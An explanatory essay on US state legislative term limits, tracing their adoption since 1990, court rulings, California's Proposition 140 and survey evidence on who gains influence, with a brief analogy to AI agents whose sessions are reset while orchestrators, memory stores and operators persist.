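# Legislative term limits, the shift of power to those who stay, and the resetting of AI agents

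## What term limits and agent resets remove, and what they leave in place

A legislative term limit is a legal cap on how long a person may hold a seat in a legislature. Since 1990, 22 US states have enacted such caps for their own legislatures, and 16 still apply them. The caps bind only legislators and don't limit the careers of most of the people around them, such as the staff who write the bills, the officials who run state agencies and the lobbyists who argue for an industry or a cause. Critics have argued since the first campaigns of 1990 that the people who stay would end up making more of the decisions.

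AI agents, which are language models that take many steps toward a task, are in a similar position to term-limited legislators. Companies often end an agent's session and start another without the earlier context, while the programs that assign the work, the files of notes from earlier sessions and the people in charge of the system remain. Both cases raise the question of who makes the decisions once a rule limits one party's tenure and nobody else's.

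A legislature full of newcomers still holds every vote it held before, but it loses institutional memory. This is the knowledge of past decisions, procedures and people that an organization needs and that somebody or something must hold. Evidence is needed to determine whether control shifts to whoever or whatever holds that knowledge.

### Who does what in a state legislature

Every state but Nebraska has two chambers, usually a house of representatives and a smaller senate. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) cites a count of 7,382 legislators and roughly 35,000 staff in 99 chambers, which range from 20 to 400 members. Some legislatures meet for a few months and pay little, so members keep other jobs. Others work full time and are more like the US Congress.

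A member introduces a bill, and a leader typically sends it to a committee, a group of members who handle one subject such as schools or taxes. The committee hears testimony, may change the text, and either drops the bill or sends it to the full chamber for a vote. If both chambers agree on the text, the bill goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Leaders are members chosen by their colleagues or their party, and much of their power comes from appointing committee chairs and deciding which bills reach a vote.

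Legislative staff are either nonpartisan or partisan. Nonpartisan staff draft bills, analyze budgets and do research for all members, so their knowledge is available to whoever wins the next election. Partisan staff work for a party caucus (the members of one party in a chamber), a leader or a single member, all of whom have political aims. A shift of influence to staff therefore means different things depending on which group gains it.

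The governor and the agencies, the departments that carry out the laws, are outside the legislature. In most states the governor proposes a budget and the legislature amends and passes it. Agencies supply information and often bills. In North Dakota they file bills before the session opens, and committee chairs commonly use these to fill the first two weeks of hearings, according to North Dakota Legislative Management's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). Lobbyists represent a client or employer. They offer legislators technical knowledge, information about who supports a bill and, in many cases, a link to campaign money.

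Nearly three-quarters of states also limit their governors, usually to two consecutive terms, as Niemi and Rulison point out. A governor's advantage over a new legislator therefore comes less from a longer memory than from a full-time office with a large staff, and from agencies whose career employees may have served under several governors.

### Consecutive limits, lifetime limits and the count of states

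A term limit, in Kousser's *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, is any law that prevents legislators from serving beyond a given number of terms or years. As OpenStax's *State Legislative Term Limits* explains, a consecutive limit lets a member return after a break, and the count then starts over. Nebraska, for example, allows two consecutive four-year terms, according to CSG Midwest's *Term-limits changes on November 2026 ballots in two Midwest states* (2025). A lifetime limit allows no return. Ballotpedia's *State legislative term limits* names six states with lifetime limits: California, Michigan, Missouri, Nevada, North Dakota and Oklahoma. The other ten states with term limits have consecutive ones.

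Term limits also vary in length. In 2011 they ranged from six to twelve years, most commonly eight, and most applied to each chamber separately, so a house member who reached the limit could run for the senate. Many did. Niemi and Rulison report that in states with limits of six to eight years, moves from house to senate rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. A new senator in a state with separate limits may therefore have already served eight years in the house. Oklahoma prevents this by counting twelve years across both chambers.

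*Impact of Term Limits Study Report* (Garty, Oban and Mitchell, 2026), a consultants' study for North Dakota's legislature, reports that 22 states have enacted term limits and 16 apply them. Twenty-one of the 22 had enacted them by 2003. North Dakota followed in November 2022, when 63% of voters approved a limit of eight years in each chamber.

Six states lost their term limits, four of them in court. Massachusetts, Washington and Wyoming had enacted theirs as ordinary statutes. A term limit adds a qualification for holding office, and in *Cathcart v. Meyer* (2004) the Wyoming Supreme Court held that only the state constitution, not a statute, can set such qualifications, as the news brief *Wyoming terminates term limits* reports. The earlier rulings in Massachusetts and Washington rested on similar grounds.

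Oregon's limits were in its constitution, unlike those of the other three states with which Garty and colleagues group it. Measure 3 of 1992 had put them there, according to the Oregon Supreme Court's *Lehman v. Bradbury* (2002). The measure also limited the terms of Oregon's members of Congress, and the court held that it had combined amendments that were not closely related. The annotations to the Oregon Legislature's *Article II* therefore list the limits as not validly adopted.

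In Idaho and Utah, legislators themselves repealed term limits. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Idaho first to repeal term limits* reported that Idaho's legislature did so in February 2002 over the governor's veto. Voters then upheld the repeal by 203,005 to 201,116, according to Ballotpedia's *Idaho Proposition 2, Repeal Term Limits for Elected Officials Referendum (2002)*. The newspaper described the law as a measure voters approved in 1994, but Kousser writes that the 1994 initiative was only advisory and that the legislature then passed the limits itself. Utah's legislators adopted limits in 1994 to head off a stricter ballot proposal and repealed them in 2003 (Utah Legislature, *Term Limit Repeal*).

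These outcomes don't show how well term limits work, because the four courts objected to the way the limits had become law, and in Wyoming and Idaho the limits ended before they had forced out any legislators.

Two recent attempts to change existing term limits also failed. North Dakota's Supreme Court threw out a ballot measure in June 2026 (Dalrymple, 2026, *North Dakota Supreme Court tosses ballot measure, finding term limits proposal unconstitutional*). Nebraska voters rejected a proposal to allow legislators a third consecutive term by 290,202 to 69,100, according to unofficial returns in NewsBreak's *Nebraska voters soundly reject proposal to extend legislative term limits*.

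### Why influence might move

One way term limits shift power is by removing members who remember earlier decisions. Suppose an agency asks a budget committee for money to replace a computer system. A member who sat on the committee eight years ago may remember that the agency made the same request then, and what became of the money. A first-term member has to ask a budget analyst, the agency itself or a lobbyist for the supplier. Niemi and Rulison describe this as an informational advantage that raises the power of governors, career officials and lobbyists relative to legislators.

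To see roughly how large the gap is, suppose a chamber has two-year terms and loses 20% of its members at each election, whatever their seniority. Of every 100 members who arrive together, 80 remain after one term, 64 after two and 51 after three. Once the distribution of seniority is stable, members at the start of a session have completed an average of (1 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 4 terms, or eight years.

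With a six-year cap, there are only three groups of members when a session opens: 100 new members for every 80 who have completed two years and 64 who have completed four. New members make up 100/244, or about 41%. Average completed service is (80 × 2 + 64 × 4) / 244, or about 1.7 years, and no member has more than four. The same method gives figures for longer caps.

| Cap on service | New members each session | Average completed service | Longest completed service |
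|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8 years | No ceiling |
| 12 years | 27% | 3.7 years | 10 years |
| 8 years | 34% | 2.4 years | 6 years |
| 6 years | 41% | 1.7 years | 4 years |

A lobbyist with 20 years in the capitol has two and a half times the experience of the average member in a chamber without a cap, and nearly twelve times under the six-year cap. The share of members with long experience may matter more than the average. Without a cap, about 11% of members have completed 20 years or more, so a committee chair can often check the lobbyist's account of the past against their own. Under every cap in the table, no member has served that long.

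The starting figure of 20% is realistic. Niemi and Rulison cite figures showing that turnover, the share of seats that pass to a new member at an election, averaged more than 50% in the 1930s and less than 25% in the 1980s. The rest of the model is simplified. It leaves out members who quit early because they see the limit coming, which lowers average service further. It also counts service in each chamber separately, which leaves out the experience senators bring from the house. Finally, it assumes that turnover has settled after the limit was introduced. When a limit first takes effect, it removes long-serving members all at once, and in Michigan's lower house the share of new members reached 60% in 1998.

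Term limits also change members' incentives. Learning how a prison budget works, or checking whether a law did what its sponsors wanted, takes effort now and brings benefits over several sessions. A member with one session left sees little of that benefit. In interviews, staff in term-limited states described losing members who would take up a policy and bring back a similar bill session after session, refining it each time. A specialist from the National Conference of State Legislatures summarized the interviews for North Dakota's legislators, as North Dakota Legislative Management recorded. Oversight of agencies probably suffers too, since it is slow work that wins few votes.

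Lack of knowledge is worst at the start of a career and lack of incentive is worst at the end, and a short cap leaves little time between the two. In the six-year example, 41% of members are in their first term, 26% are in their last permitted term, and only a third are in neither. Training and a larger staff can narrow the gap in knowledge, but neither gives a departing member a reason to start a long project. A larger staff may also become the new center of influence.

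Legislators forced out by term limits often want another office. Kousser cites a study of three California elections in which between 50% and 69% of termed-out assembly members ran for something else. Such members still have voters to impress, though perhaps not through the patient work the legislature most needs.

Besides knowledge, much of a lobbyist's influence comes from friendships with senior members, and lobbyists lose these when term limits force those members out. Niemi and Rulison report that newcomers rely on lobbyists more for information but trust them less, and that lobbyists have to work harder to persuade them. From these mechanisms, it is fairly clear that the legislature should be weaker, but much less clear which of the people who stay should gain.

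### What an AI agent is, and what a reset does to it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or code editor, so that it can take many steps toward a task. The agent's working memory is its context window, the text the model can use at one time, which includes its instructions, the steps so far and their results. A reset ends the session and starts a new one without the old context. It does not change the model's weights, the numerical values from training that encode its general abilities. The new session therefore begins with the same skill at programming or arithmetic, but with no record of earlier work unless something outside the model supplies it.

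Several things outside the model can carry information past a reset. A memory store is a set of files or a database that outlasts a session and that later sessions read. An orchestrator is the program or agent that starts other agents, gives them tasks and instructions, and collects their results. The operator is the person or organization that runs the agents and can change their instructions, permissions and stored data. Suppose an agent spends a day looking for a fault in a company's billing software and is then reset. If the orchestrator passes on only a two-line summary, and the summary omits that one repair has already failed, the next session may well try that repair again. Experiments would have to measure how much agents carry over through these channels.

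### Influence and the evidence for it

Here, influence means the difference an actor makes to decisions, and perceived influence means what respondents say that difference is. The two can easily differ. A governor who gets everything in the proposed budget may have overpowered the legislature, or may have asked only for what the legislature already wanted. An observer who sees the result will probably call the governor powerful in both cases.

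The most common evidence is opinion. Researchers have surveyed legislators in states with and without limits, and have interviewed staff, lobbyists and reporters who watched the change. These people see things that aren't in written records, such as whose phone call stopped a bill. But first-term members have no earlier legislature to compare with, and veterans who lose their seats to the limit have a reason to think the legislature got worse. Critics also made their forecasts publicly before the limits took effect, so respondents may have repeated them.

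Budgets are a more direct measure of legislators' influence. A researcher can measure how much the legislature changed the governor's proposed budget before passing it. Small changes may reflect agreement with the governor, so the measure is most useful for comparing the same state before and after term limits, or similar states with and without them.

Campaign contributions show where donors think influence lies, because an interest group has little reason to give money to people who cannot help it. Donors can be wrong, however. States also require lobbyists to register, and these registrations show how many people work at persuading the legislature. A rise in that number could mean that lobbying had become more rewarding, or that the same job took more people once lobbyists had lost their old friendships with legislators.

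All these measures need a comparison with states that have no term limits, because legislatures also change for other reasons. The specialist who addressed North Dakota's legislators in January 2026 told them that turnover was rising in nearly every state, with or without limits. The states are decent subjects for such comparisons. Kousser notes that they share the same separation of powers and have broadly similar societies, while neighbors such as Ohio and Indiana have sharply different rules.

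Ohio and Indiana also show why it is hard to isolate the effect of term limits. Ohio limits its legislators to eight years in each chamber and Indiana has no limits, but when Kousser wrote, Ohio's legislature also met for almost twice as long as Indiana's and had three times the staff. States did not adopt limits at random, either. Nearly all the states that adopted them allow citizens to put laws on the ballot, and a state where voters can bypass the legislature may treat its legislators differently in other ways too.

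## 1990 to 1995: voters adopt limits and each side predicts who will gain

Term limits spread mostly because citizens could put laws on the ballot, since few legislators would vote to end their own careers. Voters in Oklahoma, Colorado and California adopted the first of the current limits by initiative in 1990. Kousser describes the Oklahoma and California campaigns as mostly homegrown. A week before California voted, *Term Limitation* (Fund 1990) reported polls in which more than 70% of Americans backed limits for elected officials.

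National groups such as U.S. Term Limits then took over much of the organizing. Washington's voters rejected limits in 1991 and accepted them a year later. In November 1992, voters in 14 states with two-fifths of the country's population passed limits on legislators, according to Reason's *The Limits of Reform*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that favored limits, counts 18 states that passed legislative limits between 1990 and 1995, with average support of 68%. Louisiana's legislators proposed limits on themselves in 1995 although their state has no initiative process, and Kousser found no other legislature that had done so.

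Term limits appealed to people who agreed on little else. The Heritage Foundation's *Term Limits* lists both the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative columnist George Will as supporters of the idea. Republicans included congressional term limits in their 1988 platform and again in their 1994 campaign program, the Contract with America.

### The Supreme Court leaves only the states

Many of the campaigns sought to limit terms in Congress as well as in state legislatures. By 1995, Arkansas and 22 other states had limited the terms of their own members of Congress, according to EBSCO's *United States Term Limits v. Thornton*. The Arkansas amendment kept a candidate's name off the ballot after three terms in the US House or two in the Senate. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *United States Term Limits v. Thornton* explains that voters could still write the name in, so the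 amendment's defenders argued that it barred nobody from serving.

In *U.S. Term Limits, Inc. v. Thornton* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by five votes to four. The federal Constitution requires a member of the House to be at least 25, to have been a citizen for seven years and to live in the state. The majority held that states could not add to these qualifications. Justice John Paul Stevens appealed to the principle "that the people should choose whom they please to govern them" (Los Angeles Times, *Ruling on Term Limits*). The House of Representatives had already voted down four versions of a constitutional amendment to limit congressional terms (Niemi and Rulison).

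Limits on state legislators survived because they fall under state constitutional law. State legislatures therefore became the only place to test arguments often made about Congress. They are an imperfect substitute, since many meet for only part of the year.

### Proposition 140 and the legislature's own budget

California's term-limits initiative, Proposition 140, passed on November 6, 1990 with 52.2% of the vote, according to *Limits on Terms of Office, Legislators' Retirement, Legislative Operating Costs* (1990), the record of the ballot summary. That was far below the average for such measures. The initiative allowed three two-year terms in the Assembly, the lower house, and two four-year terms in the Senate. It also limited the governor and other statewide officials to two terms, ended legislators' state pensions for future service and capped what the legislature could spend on itself.

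Legislators sued, and in *Legislature v. Eu* (1991) the California Supreme Court upheld everything except the loss of pensions for members already in office. The text did not make clear whether the limits were consecutive or lifetime. The court chose lifetime, partly because opponents had used that or similar wording 11 times in the voters' pamphlet and supporters had never contradicted them. The judges thought a consecutive limit would be easy to evade. When Alabama's limit stopped Governor George Wallace from running in 1966, his wife Lurleen ran in his place and won, and he won the office back in 1970.

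The spending cap for the following year was $950,000 per member or 80% of the previous year's spending, whichever was less. For 120 members, the per-member limit came to $114 million, so the cap meant a 35% cut from the roughly $176 million the legislature had received for 1990–91. The state's Legislative Analyst, who advises both parties on the budget, had told voters to expect a cut of 38%, or $70 million.

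The best scholarly estimate of the actual cut is lower. *Adapting to Term Limits* (Cain and Kousser, 2004) reports that the legislature's annual budget fell 22%, from $214 million to $167.5 million. Its starting figure is $38 million higher than the court's, so the two probably cover different items. By either account, the cut was at least a fifth.

Staff began to leave long before the limits removed any members. Legislators told the court that more than 640 employees would be gone by March 1, 1991, and the measure's defenders did not dispute the figure. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Slicing at the Heart, Not the Fat* gave matching numbers that June, reporting that 200 people had left the Senate and that the Assembly was eliminating 444 positions. Each Assembly member's office budget fell from $287,000 to $200,900, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Budget Cuts Cost Area Legislators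 16 Staff Members*, and both chambers offered staff incentives to leave.

Cain and Kousser found that the legislature had only 12.5% fewer staff in 1996 than in 1988. Spending fell further, partly because many of the most senior, best-paid employees had left. The drop in headcount therefore understates how much experience the legislature lost.

Supporters of Proposition 140 had promised that the cuts would remove "political staffers". But the measure limited only total spending, and legislators chose where to cut. They largely spared their personal staffs, who often give partisan advice, and cut nonpartisan experts instead. Cain and Kousser tracked the Legislative Analyst's Office and the research offices of the two chambers. Each lost at least a third of its positions, and the Assembly Office of Research closed. The Legislative Analyst's Office stopped analyzing the cost of bills before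 they reached the appropriations committees, which decide on spending.

In June 1991 the legislature sent termination notices to the staff of the Legislative Analyst and the Auditor General. Closing the two offices would have saved $20 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 140 May Close Budget, Fiscal Offices* reported that a lawyer for the initiative's authors called the move a legal trick to pressure the court. The court suspended the spending cap until it ruled in October, and the Legislative Analyst's Office survived in a smaller form.

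### Why California is a difficult test case

A critic in The American Prospect (1991) argued that a legislature's ability to form its own judgment comes from members who specialize, members who stay long enough to learn their specialty, and staff who can analyze what they are told. Proposition 140 reduced both tenure and staff. If California's legislature later made fewer changes to the governor's budget, the reason could be that members no longer understood it, that the Legislative Analyst had fewer people to explain it, or both.

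Because of the staff cut, California's experience also probably understates how much power staff gain from term limits alone and overstates how much governors and lobbyists gain. Opponents of limits expected legislative staff to gain power over inexperienced members, but the experts who lost their jobs could not. With fewer nonpartisan analysts to consult, new members had more reason to ask an agency or a lobbyist.

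The staff cuts came in 1991, while the limits did not force out Assembly members until 1996 or senators until 1998. A change that appeared in 1992 is therefore more likely to come from the loss of staff than from the limits. But Cain and Kousser show that some members left early for other jobs once they knew their time was short, so both the staff cuts and the limits had effects even in these years.

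Comparing the chambers is of limited help because the one with the more experienced staff again had the more experienced members. Cain and Kousser cite figures showing that the average tenure of the Assembly's chief committee staff fell from 8.7 years in 1989 to four in 2000. In the Senate, it rose from 5.3 years in 1990 to 7.8 in 2000, after leaders told new committee chairs to keep the staff they inherited for at least six months. Senators were also more experienced than Assembly members, since many had served in the lower house. A state that limited terms without changing its staff would provide a cleaner test.

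### The supporters' case

Supporters argued that long careers tie legislators to lobbyists. A lobbyist who helps a new member with information and campaign money benefits for as long as the member stays in office, and a term limit would end that benefit sooner. *Term limits*, an article on the federal deficit, claims that the longer officials serve in Congress, the more lobbyists influence them and the further they drift from the wishes of voters.

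The model chamber from the first section, where 20% of members leave at each election, gives a rough estimate of this loss. Without a cap, a new member stays an average of five terms, or ten years. Under a six-year cap, the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 terms, or about 4.9 years. If a lobbyist needs a year to win a member's trust, the relationship then lasts nine years without the cap and just under four with it, and the lobbyist has to start again with a new member about twice as often.

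The list of Proposition 140's opponents fits this argument to some extent. Those who signed against it included officers of the state's teachers' association, a conservation league and a firefighters' organization, all of which had an interest in what the legislature did. Such groups would have had less reason to object if they had expected to gain from inexperienced members. But they may have disliked the cuts in staff or agreed with the majority party's leaders, and the executive director of a business league signed in favor of the measure.

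In his 1992 book *Restoration*, George Will made a different case for limits, blaming members' careerism for weakening Congress. *A Cap on Political Careerism*, in The Christian Science Monitor, summarized his view that members who want to stay in office buy support with public money and stop deliberating. Will told a Harvard audience that the presidency had gained power Congress lost and that limits would restore Congress, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Will Supports Term Limits*. Polsby, in a review also titled *Restoration*, found the book "rambling and untidy" but conceded that it contained the beginnings of a causal theory.

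Will predicted the opposite of what opponents expected for executives. But he proposed a twelve-year cap, under which members in the model average more than twice the experience they would under a six-year cap. Evidence that governors gained power under California's limits would therefore count more against short caps than against his.

Supporters also attacked the experts who disagreed with them. In *Why Political Scientists Oppose Term Limits*, Petracca (1992) suggested that his fellow political scientists opposed limits partly because they had helped turn legislatures into professional bodies and thought poorly of the average voter. He may have been right about their motives, but that doesn't affect whether their forecasts would come true.

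### The opponents' case

Opponents focused on new members' inexperience. Six weeks before the California vote, one of them argued in the Los Angeles Times (1990) that term limits would shift power from elected legislators to people voters can't remove, because newcomers have to learn legislative routines and the history behind each proposal from staff, officials and lobbyists.

California's legislators made more specific predictions in their lawsuit. They expected the governor to gain because inexperienced members would be open to pressure through the governor's appointment power. They also argued that interest groups could wait for a program's sponsor to leave and then dismantle it, and that with fewer experts on staff, the legislature would become "an essentially reactive body" that depended on lobbyists for information.

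*Prop. 140 Aftereffects*, a reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times in November 1991, claimed that this was already happening. Citing the newspaper's own reporting, the writer complained that the quickest way for a legislator to learn about a bill was now to phone an interested lobbyist's staff. This is only an anecdote, but if the account is accurate, the cause was probably the staff cut, since the limits had not yet removed anyone.

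*Legislative Term Limits*, an essay opposing them, challenges the idea that lobbyists lose their investment. Many lobbyists begin their careers in the legislature. A committee chair forced out by term limits can take a job with the industry the committee dealt with and bring along their knowledge and friendships.

The measure's defenders responded to some of these arguments. They told the California court that the governor also faced a two-term limit, though that limit did not apply to career officials in the agencies. They also said that the legislature's budget had grown by 838% between 1968 and 1990, while the governor's had grown by only 417%. After a 38% cut, the legislature's growth would still have been about 480%. But growth rates don't show which branch had enough staff to check the other. In *Real Term Limits*, Bandow (1995) called the prediction that lobbyists and congressional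 staff would gain power unconvincing.

The court declined to choose between the forecasts. It called the long-term effects "simply unfathomable at this time" and left it to legislators or voters to propose a new amendment if the results were bad.

### How both sides could be right

Both arguments can be true, because one is about a lobbyist's friendships and the other is about a lobbyist's knowledge. When the chair of the health committee reaches the limit, a hospital lobbyist who has known the chair for 15 years loses a friend on the committee, but the new chair may need the same lobbyist to explain hospital funding.

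Whether the lobbyist benefits from that trade depends largely on who else can explain hospital funding. If the legislature has a nonpartisan analyst who can, the chair can check the lobbyist's version. Lobbyists who relied on old friendships would lose influence, while an association with its own research department, or a newcomer without such friendships, might gain it. A study that measured only whether lobbyists as a group had become more powerful could find no change even if influence had moved from some of them to others.

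The predictions for the other groups are easier to set against each other.

| Group | Supporters expected | Opponents expected | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists | A loss, as ties to long-serving members end | A gain, as new members need information | Separate measures of access, reliance on lobbyists and results |
| Legislative staff | No great gain | A gain, because they hold the institutional memory | States that limited terms without cutting staff |
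| Governors and agencies | No gain, or a loss to a more independent legislature | A gain, with weaker scrutiny of budgets and programs | How much legislators change the governor's budget, and how often they investigate agencies |
| Legislative leaders | A loss of entrenched control, to the benefit of other members | A loss of experience, to the benefit of outsiders | Who makes the decisions that leaders used to make |

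Both sides expected leaders to serve for shorter periods, so evidence of weaker leaders would not show which side was right. Governors' power is a better test, because the two sides expected different results and budget records can show how much of a governor's proposal legislators rewrote.

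## 1995 to 2002: the first surveys of legislators and lobbyists

Researchers first tested these predictions by asking people who worked in the state capitols. The political scientists John Carey, Richard Niemi and Lynda Powell surveyed legislators in all 50 states in the spring of 1995, and did so again with Gary Moncrief in 2002. In between, Moncrief and Joel Thompson surveyed lobbyists in five term-limited states. The answers of both legislators and lobbyists suggested that governors had gained influence. Lobbyists also thought that the interest groups they represent had gained influence, but the legislators' answers gave little sign of that.

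All three surveys measured perceived influence, so it matters a good deal who answered and what they were comparing.

### How the researchers surveyed legislators

For *State Legislative Survey and Contextual Data, 1995*, Carey, Niemi and Powell (2000) mailed questionnaires to sitting legislators and to people who had served in 1993 or 1994. They sampled at least 70 members per chamber, or the whole chamber if it had fewer, and sampled more in states with larger populations. They also included every presiding officer, majority leader and minority leader. The response rate was 47%.

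The questionnaire asked about the relative influence of party leaders, staff and others on legislative outcomes, and how that influence had recently changed. It also asked whether respondents supported term limits and whether they had taken a position on them while campaigning. A researcher can use those last two questions to check whether opponents of limits gave gloomier answers.

Nearly 20 states were about to apply term limits when the questionnaires went out, but no limit had yet kept an incumbent off the ballot. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures: A New Survey of the 50 States* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports that this first happened in 1996. Any difference in 1995 between states with and without limits therefore came from the prospect of limits or from something else about those states.

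By the second survey, in 2002, term limits had forced out members in 11 states. The researchers wrote to all 7,430 state legislators in February and sent reminders in March and May. *2002 State Legislative Survey* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2008) gives a response rate of 40.1%, or about 2,980 legislators.

With that many replies, chance error is small, and the greater risk is that the 60% who did not reply held different views. Suppose 60% of respondents in states with limits called the governor very influential, compared with 50% elsewhere. If only 43% of the nonrespondents in states with limits agreed, the true figure there would be about 50% (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 43), and the difference would disappear.

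The researchers reduced this risk by weighting the replies. They estimated how likely each kind of legislator was to reply and gave more weight to the kinds that seldom did, so a respondent from a group with a 25% response rate counted twice as much as one from a group with a 50% rate. Weighting corrects only for traits the researchers recorded, so it can't account for members who threw the questionnaire away because they had lost interest in the legislature but had the same recorded traits as those who replied.

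Some answers were also plainly wrong. According to the documentation, one respondent claimed to have won a general election with 10% of the vote, which is possible only in the few places where a district elects many members (the largest elects 12). Researchers can check such a claim against the official returns, but they have no similar record for checking answers about influence.

### Governors gain and leaders lose

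Carey, Niemi and Powell published their results from 1995 in *Term Limits in State Legislatures* (2000), which drew on nearly 3,000 survey responses and on interviews with 22 legislative leaders in four states with limits. They concluded that limits appeared to be moving power away from majority party leaders and "toward governors and possibly legislative staffers". The finding about staff was tentative, although opponents of limits had predicted that staff would probably gain power.

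The 2002 survey also showed stronger governors and weaker majority party leaders. In their 2006 article, Carey and colleagues added that the bureaucracy had gained power and committee chairs had lost it. Their summary of the results no longer mentioned staff.

The finding about agencies is less secure than the one about governors. Wikisum's *Carey, Moncrief, Niemi, and Powell*, a set of unsigned notes by graduate students, summarizes a 2003 conference draft of the same study. According to the notes, legislators in states with limits rated governors higher and leaders and committee chairs lower, but there was little difference for bureaucrats, interest groups or staff. Wikisum warns readers not to rely on the notes. If they are accurate, the gain for agencies emerged only in a later analysis of the same answers and may depend on the method of analysis. Niemi still thought the finding about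 agencies sound in 2011, when he and Rulison wrote that legislators and other observers in term-limited states credit both governors and civil servants with more influence than those in other states do.

Another of the students' objections applies to the finding about governors. The surveys compare different states, and governors may already have been stronger in the states that adopted limits. Wikisum suggests that a governor's existing advantage could even have helped bring about the limits.

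The 1995 survey offers a way to test this, because it came before term limits forced anyone out. If legislators in the states with limits rated their governors 0.3 points higher than legislators elsewhere in both years, those states probably had stronger governors all along. If the gap grew from 0.1 points to 0.5, the loss of experienced members would be a much more likely cause. The published conclusions suggest a growing effect, since only the later one includes agencies and committee chairs, but a longer list of affected groups is weaker evidence than a measured change in the gap.

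Leaders lost influence in 1995, before any member had been barred from running. Carey and colleagues argued that the effects of limits began as soon as the laws passed. This is plausible, because much of a leader's power rests on future rewards. A speaker's offer to make a loyal member a committee chair in six years is less persuasive once both of them know they'll be gone by then. A committee chair's authority depends more on knowing the subject, and the chair keeps that knowledge until leaving. According to the students' notes, party leaders lost influence before committee chairs, which is consistent with this explanation.

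A later survey, reported in Anderson, Butler and Harbridge's *Legislative Institutions as a Source of Party Leaders' Influence*, asked legislators about their own decisions. It probably gives better evidence of leaders' power than general ratings do, because members know more about what influences their own votes than about who holds power in the capitol. Legislators gave the most weight to their own views, but those in states without term limits gave more weight to their leaders' preferences than those in term-limited states did.

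### What a rating of influence measures

Even a careful rating can be hard to interpret. *Formal and perceived leadership power in U.S. state legislatures* (2011) compared the powers that written rules give legislative leaders with legislators' ratings of how powerful their leaders were. The two measures were uncorrelated, and models of why some leaders are more powerful than others led to different conclusions depending on which measure was used.

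The legislators could still have been right. A speaker may have the right to appoint every committee chair but be too weak politically to refuse anyone, and members would notice that weakness even though the rules would not reflect it. But a drop in leaders' ratings can't be used to measure a loss of formal powers, because members may stop fearing a speaker even when no rule has changed.

The surveys also measured relative influence, so a gain for governors and a loss for leaders may be the same change recorded twice. If a speaker used to make the governor bargain over road spending, and an inexperienced successor accepts the governor's figure, members will probably rate the governor as stronger and the speaker as weaker, although the governor has done nothing new. The governor does have more control over road spending, but the two ratings are not independent evidence of that change.

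Respondents also judge their own states by different standards. A member of a small part-time legislature may call a governor "very influential" for getting most of a budget through, while a member of a full-time one expects that of any governor. Averaging thousands of answers does not remove this problem, because states with limits tend to have different kinds of legislatures from those without.

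### Conscience, the state and the district

Carey and colleagues also asked legislators how they did their jobs. In the 1995 survey, members in states with limits reported spending less time securing pork, public money for projects in their own districts. They also gave higher priority to the needs of the whole state and to their own conscience, relative to their districts' interests. The 2002 survey asked whether respondents followed their conscience or their constituents' wishes, and members under limits again felt less bound to their districts. The researchers called this a "Burkean shift", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century British politician who told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his judgment and not just his obedience.

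George Will had hoped for something close to this shift. It also matters for who gains influence, because a member who gives less attention to the district can give more to somebody else. In the 2006 article, Carey and colleagues said only that such members become more attentive to "other concerns", which could include the governor's program as well as the public good.

Student notes on Wikisum propose an explanation based on ambition rather than conscience. Limits stop ambitious members from keeping their seats, so they plan to run for higher offices with more voters. A house member who intends to run for a senate seat covering three house districts has good reason to worry about the schools in all three. Niemi and Rulison report that members in states with limits are more likely to run for another office, even after researchers control for other influences.

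The campaigns for term limits had told legislators for years that the public was tired of pork and fundraising. Members in those states may also have reported less of both because they had learned that this answer sounded best, whatever they did with their time. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* described the change as one that legislators themselves reported.

Other evidence only partly supports the Burkean shift. Niemi and Rulison cite a 2007 study of voting records by Gerald Wright, who found no sign that term-limited legislators represented their districts less faithfully. That may be consistent with the shift, since a member can vote on taxes as the district would like and still spend fewer hours getting its bridge repaired. The later Joint Project on Term Limits is harder to reconcile with the surveys, because Niemi and Rulison quote it as saying that term-limited members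 paid less attention to statewide needs, too. It's therefore reasonable to accept that limits reduced work for the district, but much less certain that the state as a whole benefited.

### What lobbyists reported

Moncrief and Thompson (2001), in *On the Outside Looking In*, surveyed lobbyists in five states with term limits and found a "strong consensus" that limits had shifted influence from the legislature to the governor, administrative agencies and interest groups. In a shorter article the same year, *Lobbyists' Views on Term Limits*, they added that respondents believed limits had changed the nature of lobbyists' own work.

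The Christian Science Monitor's *Why clout of lobbyists is growing* reports that some 74% of the lobbyists in the survey said legislators knew less about the issues than before term limits, and more than 60% said term limits had given interest groups more clout. The rest, up to two in five, either saw no gain for interest groups or gave no opinion.

Their answers about the legislature's internal workings varied considerably between states. Moncrief and Thompson attributed part of this variation to professionalism, the degree to which a legislature resembles a full-time body with proper salaries and staff. Anyone making a general claim about what limits do inside legislatures therefore needs to specify the kind of legislature.

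Lobbyists were also describing an early stage of term limits. Before the elections of 2000, only California and Maine had replaced nearly all the members of at least one chamber because of limits. Nine other states had lost at least one group of members. So in most states with limits, lobbyists still dealt with some legislators who had served for years before anyone was forced out.

Another weakness of the survey is that all five states had term limits. Experienced people in many lines of work think newcomers know less than their predecessors did, so lobbyists in states without limits might have made similar complaints. Without their answers, it's impossible to tell how much of the 74% was due to term limits.

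The table lists the changes the researchers named when they summarized each survey.

| Group | Legislators, 1995 | Legislators, 2002 | Lobbyists, published 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors | More influence | More influence | More influence |
| Agencies | Not named | More influence | More influence |
| Interest groups | Not named | Not named | More influence |
| Legislative staff | Possibly more | Not named | Not named |
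| Majority party leaders | Less influence | Less influence | Not named separately; the legislature as a whole lost |
| Committee chairs | Not named | Less influence | Not named separately; the legislature as a whole lost |

### Why the two groups disagreed about interest groups

The lobbyist survey and the 2002 legislator survey probably produced different results because they made different comparisons. Legislators rated influence in their own state, and the researchers then compared states with and without limits. Lobbyists had to compare the present with the past themselves and decide how much of the difference was due to term limits. Rivalry between research teams is an unlikely explanation, since Moncrief worked on both surveys.

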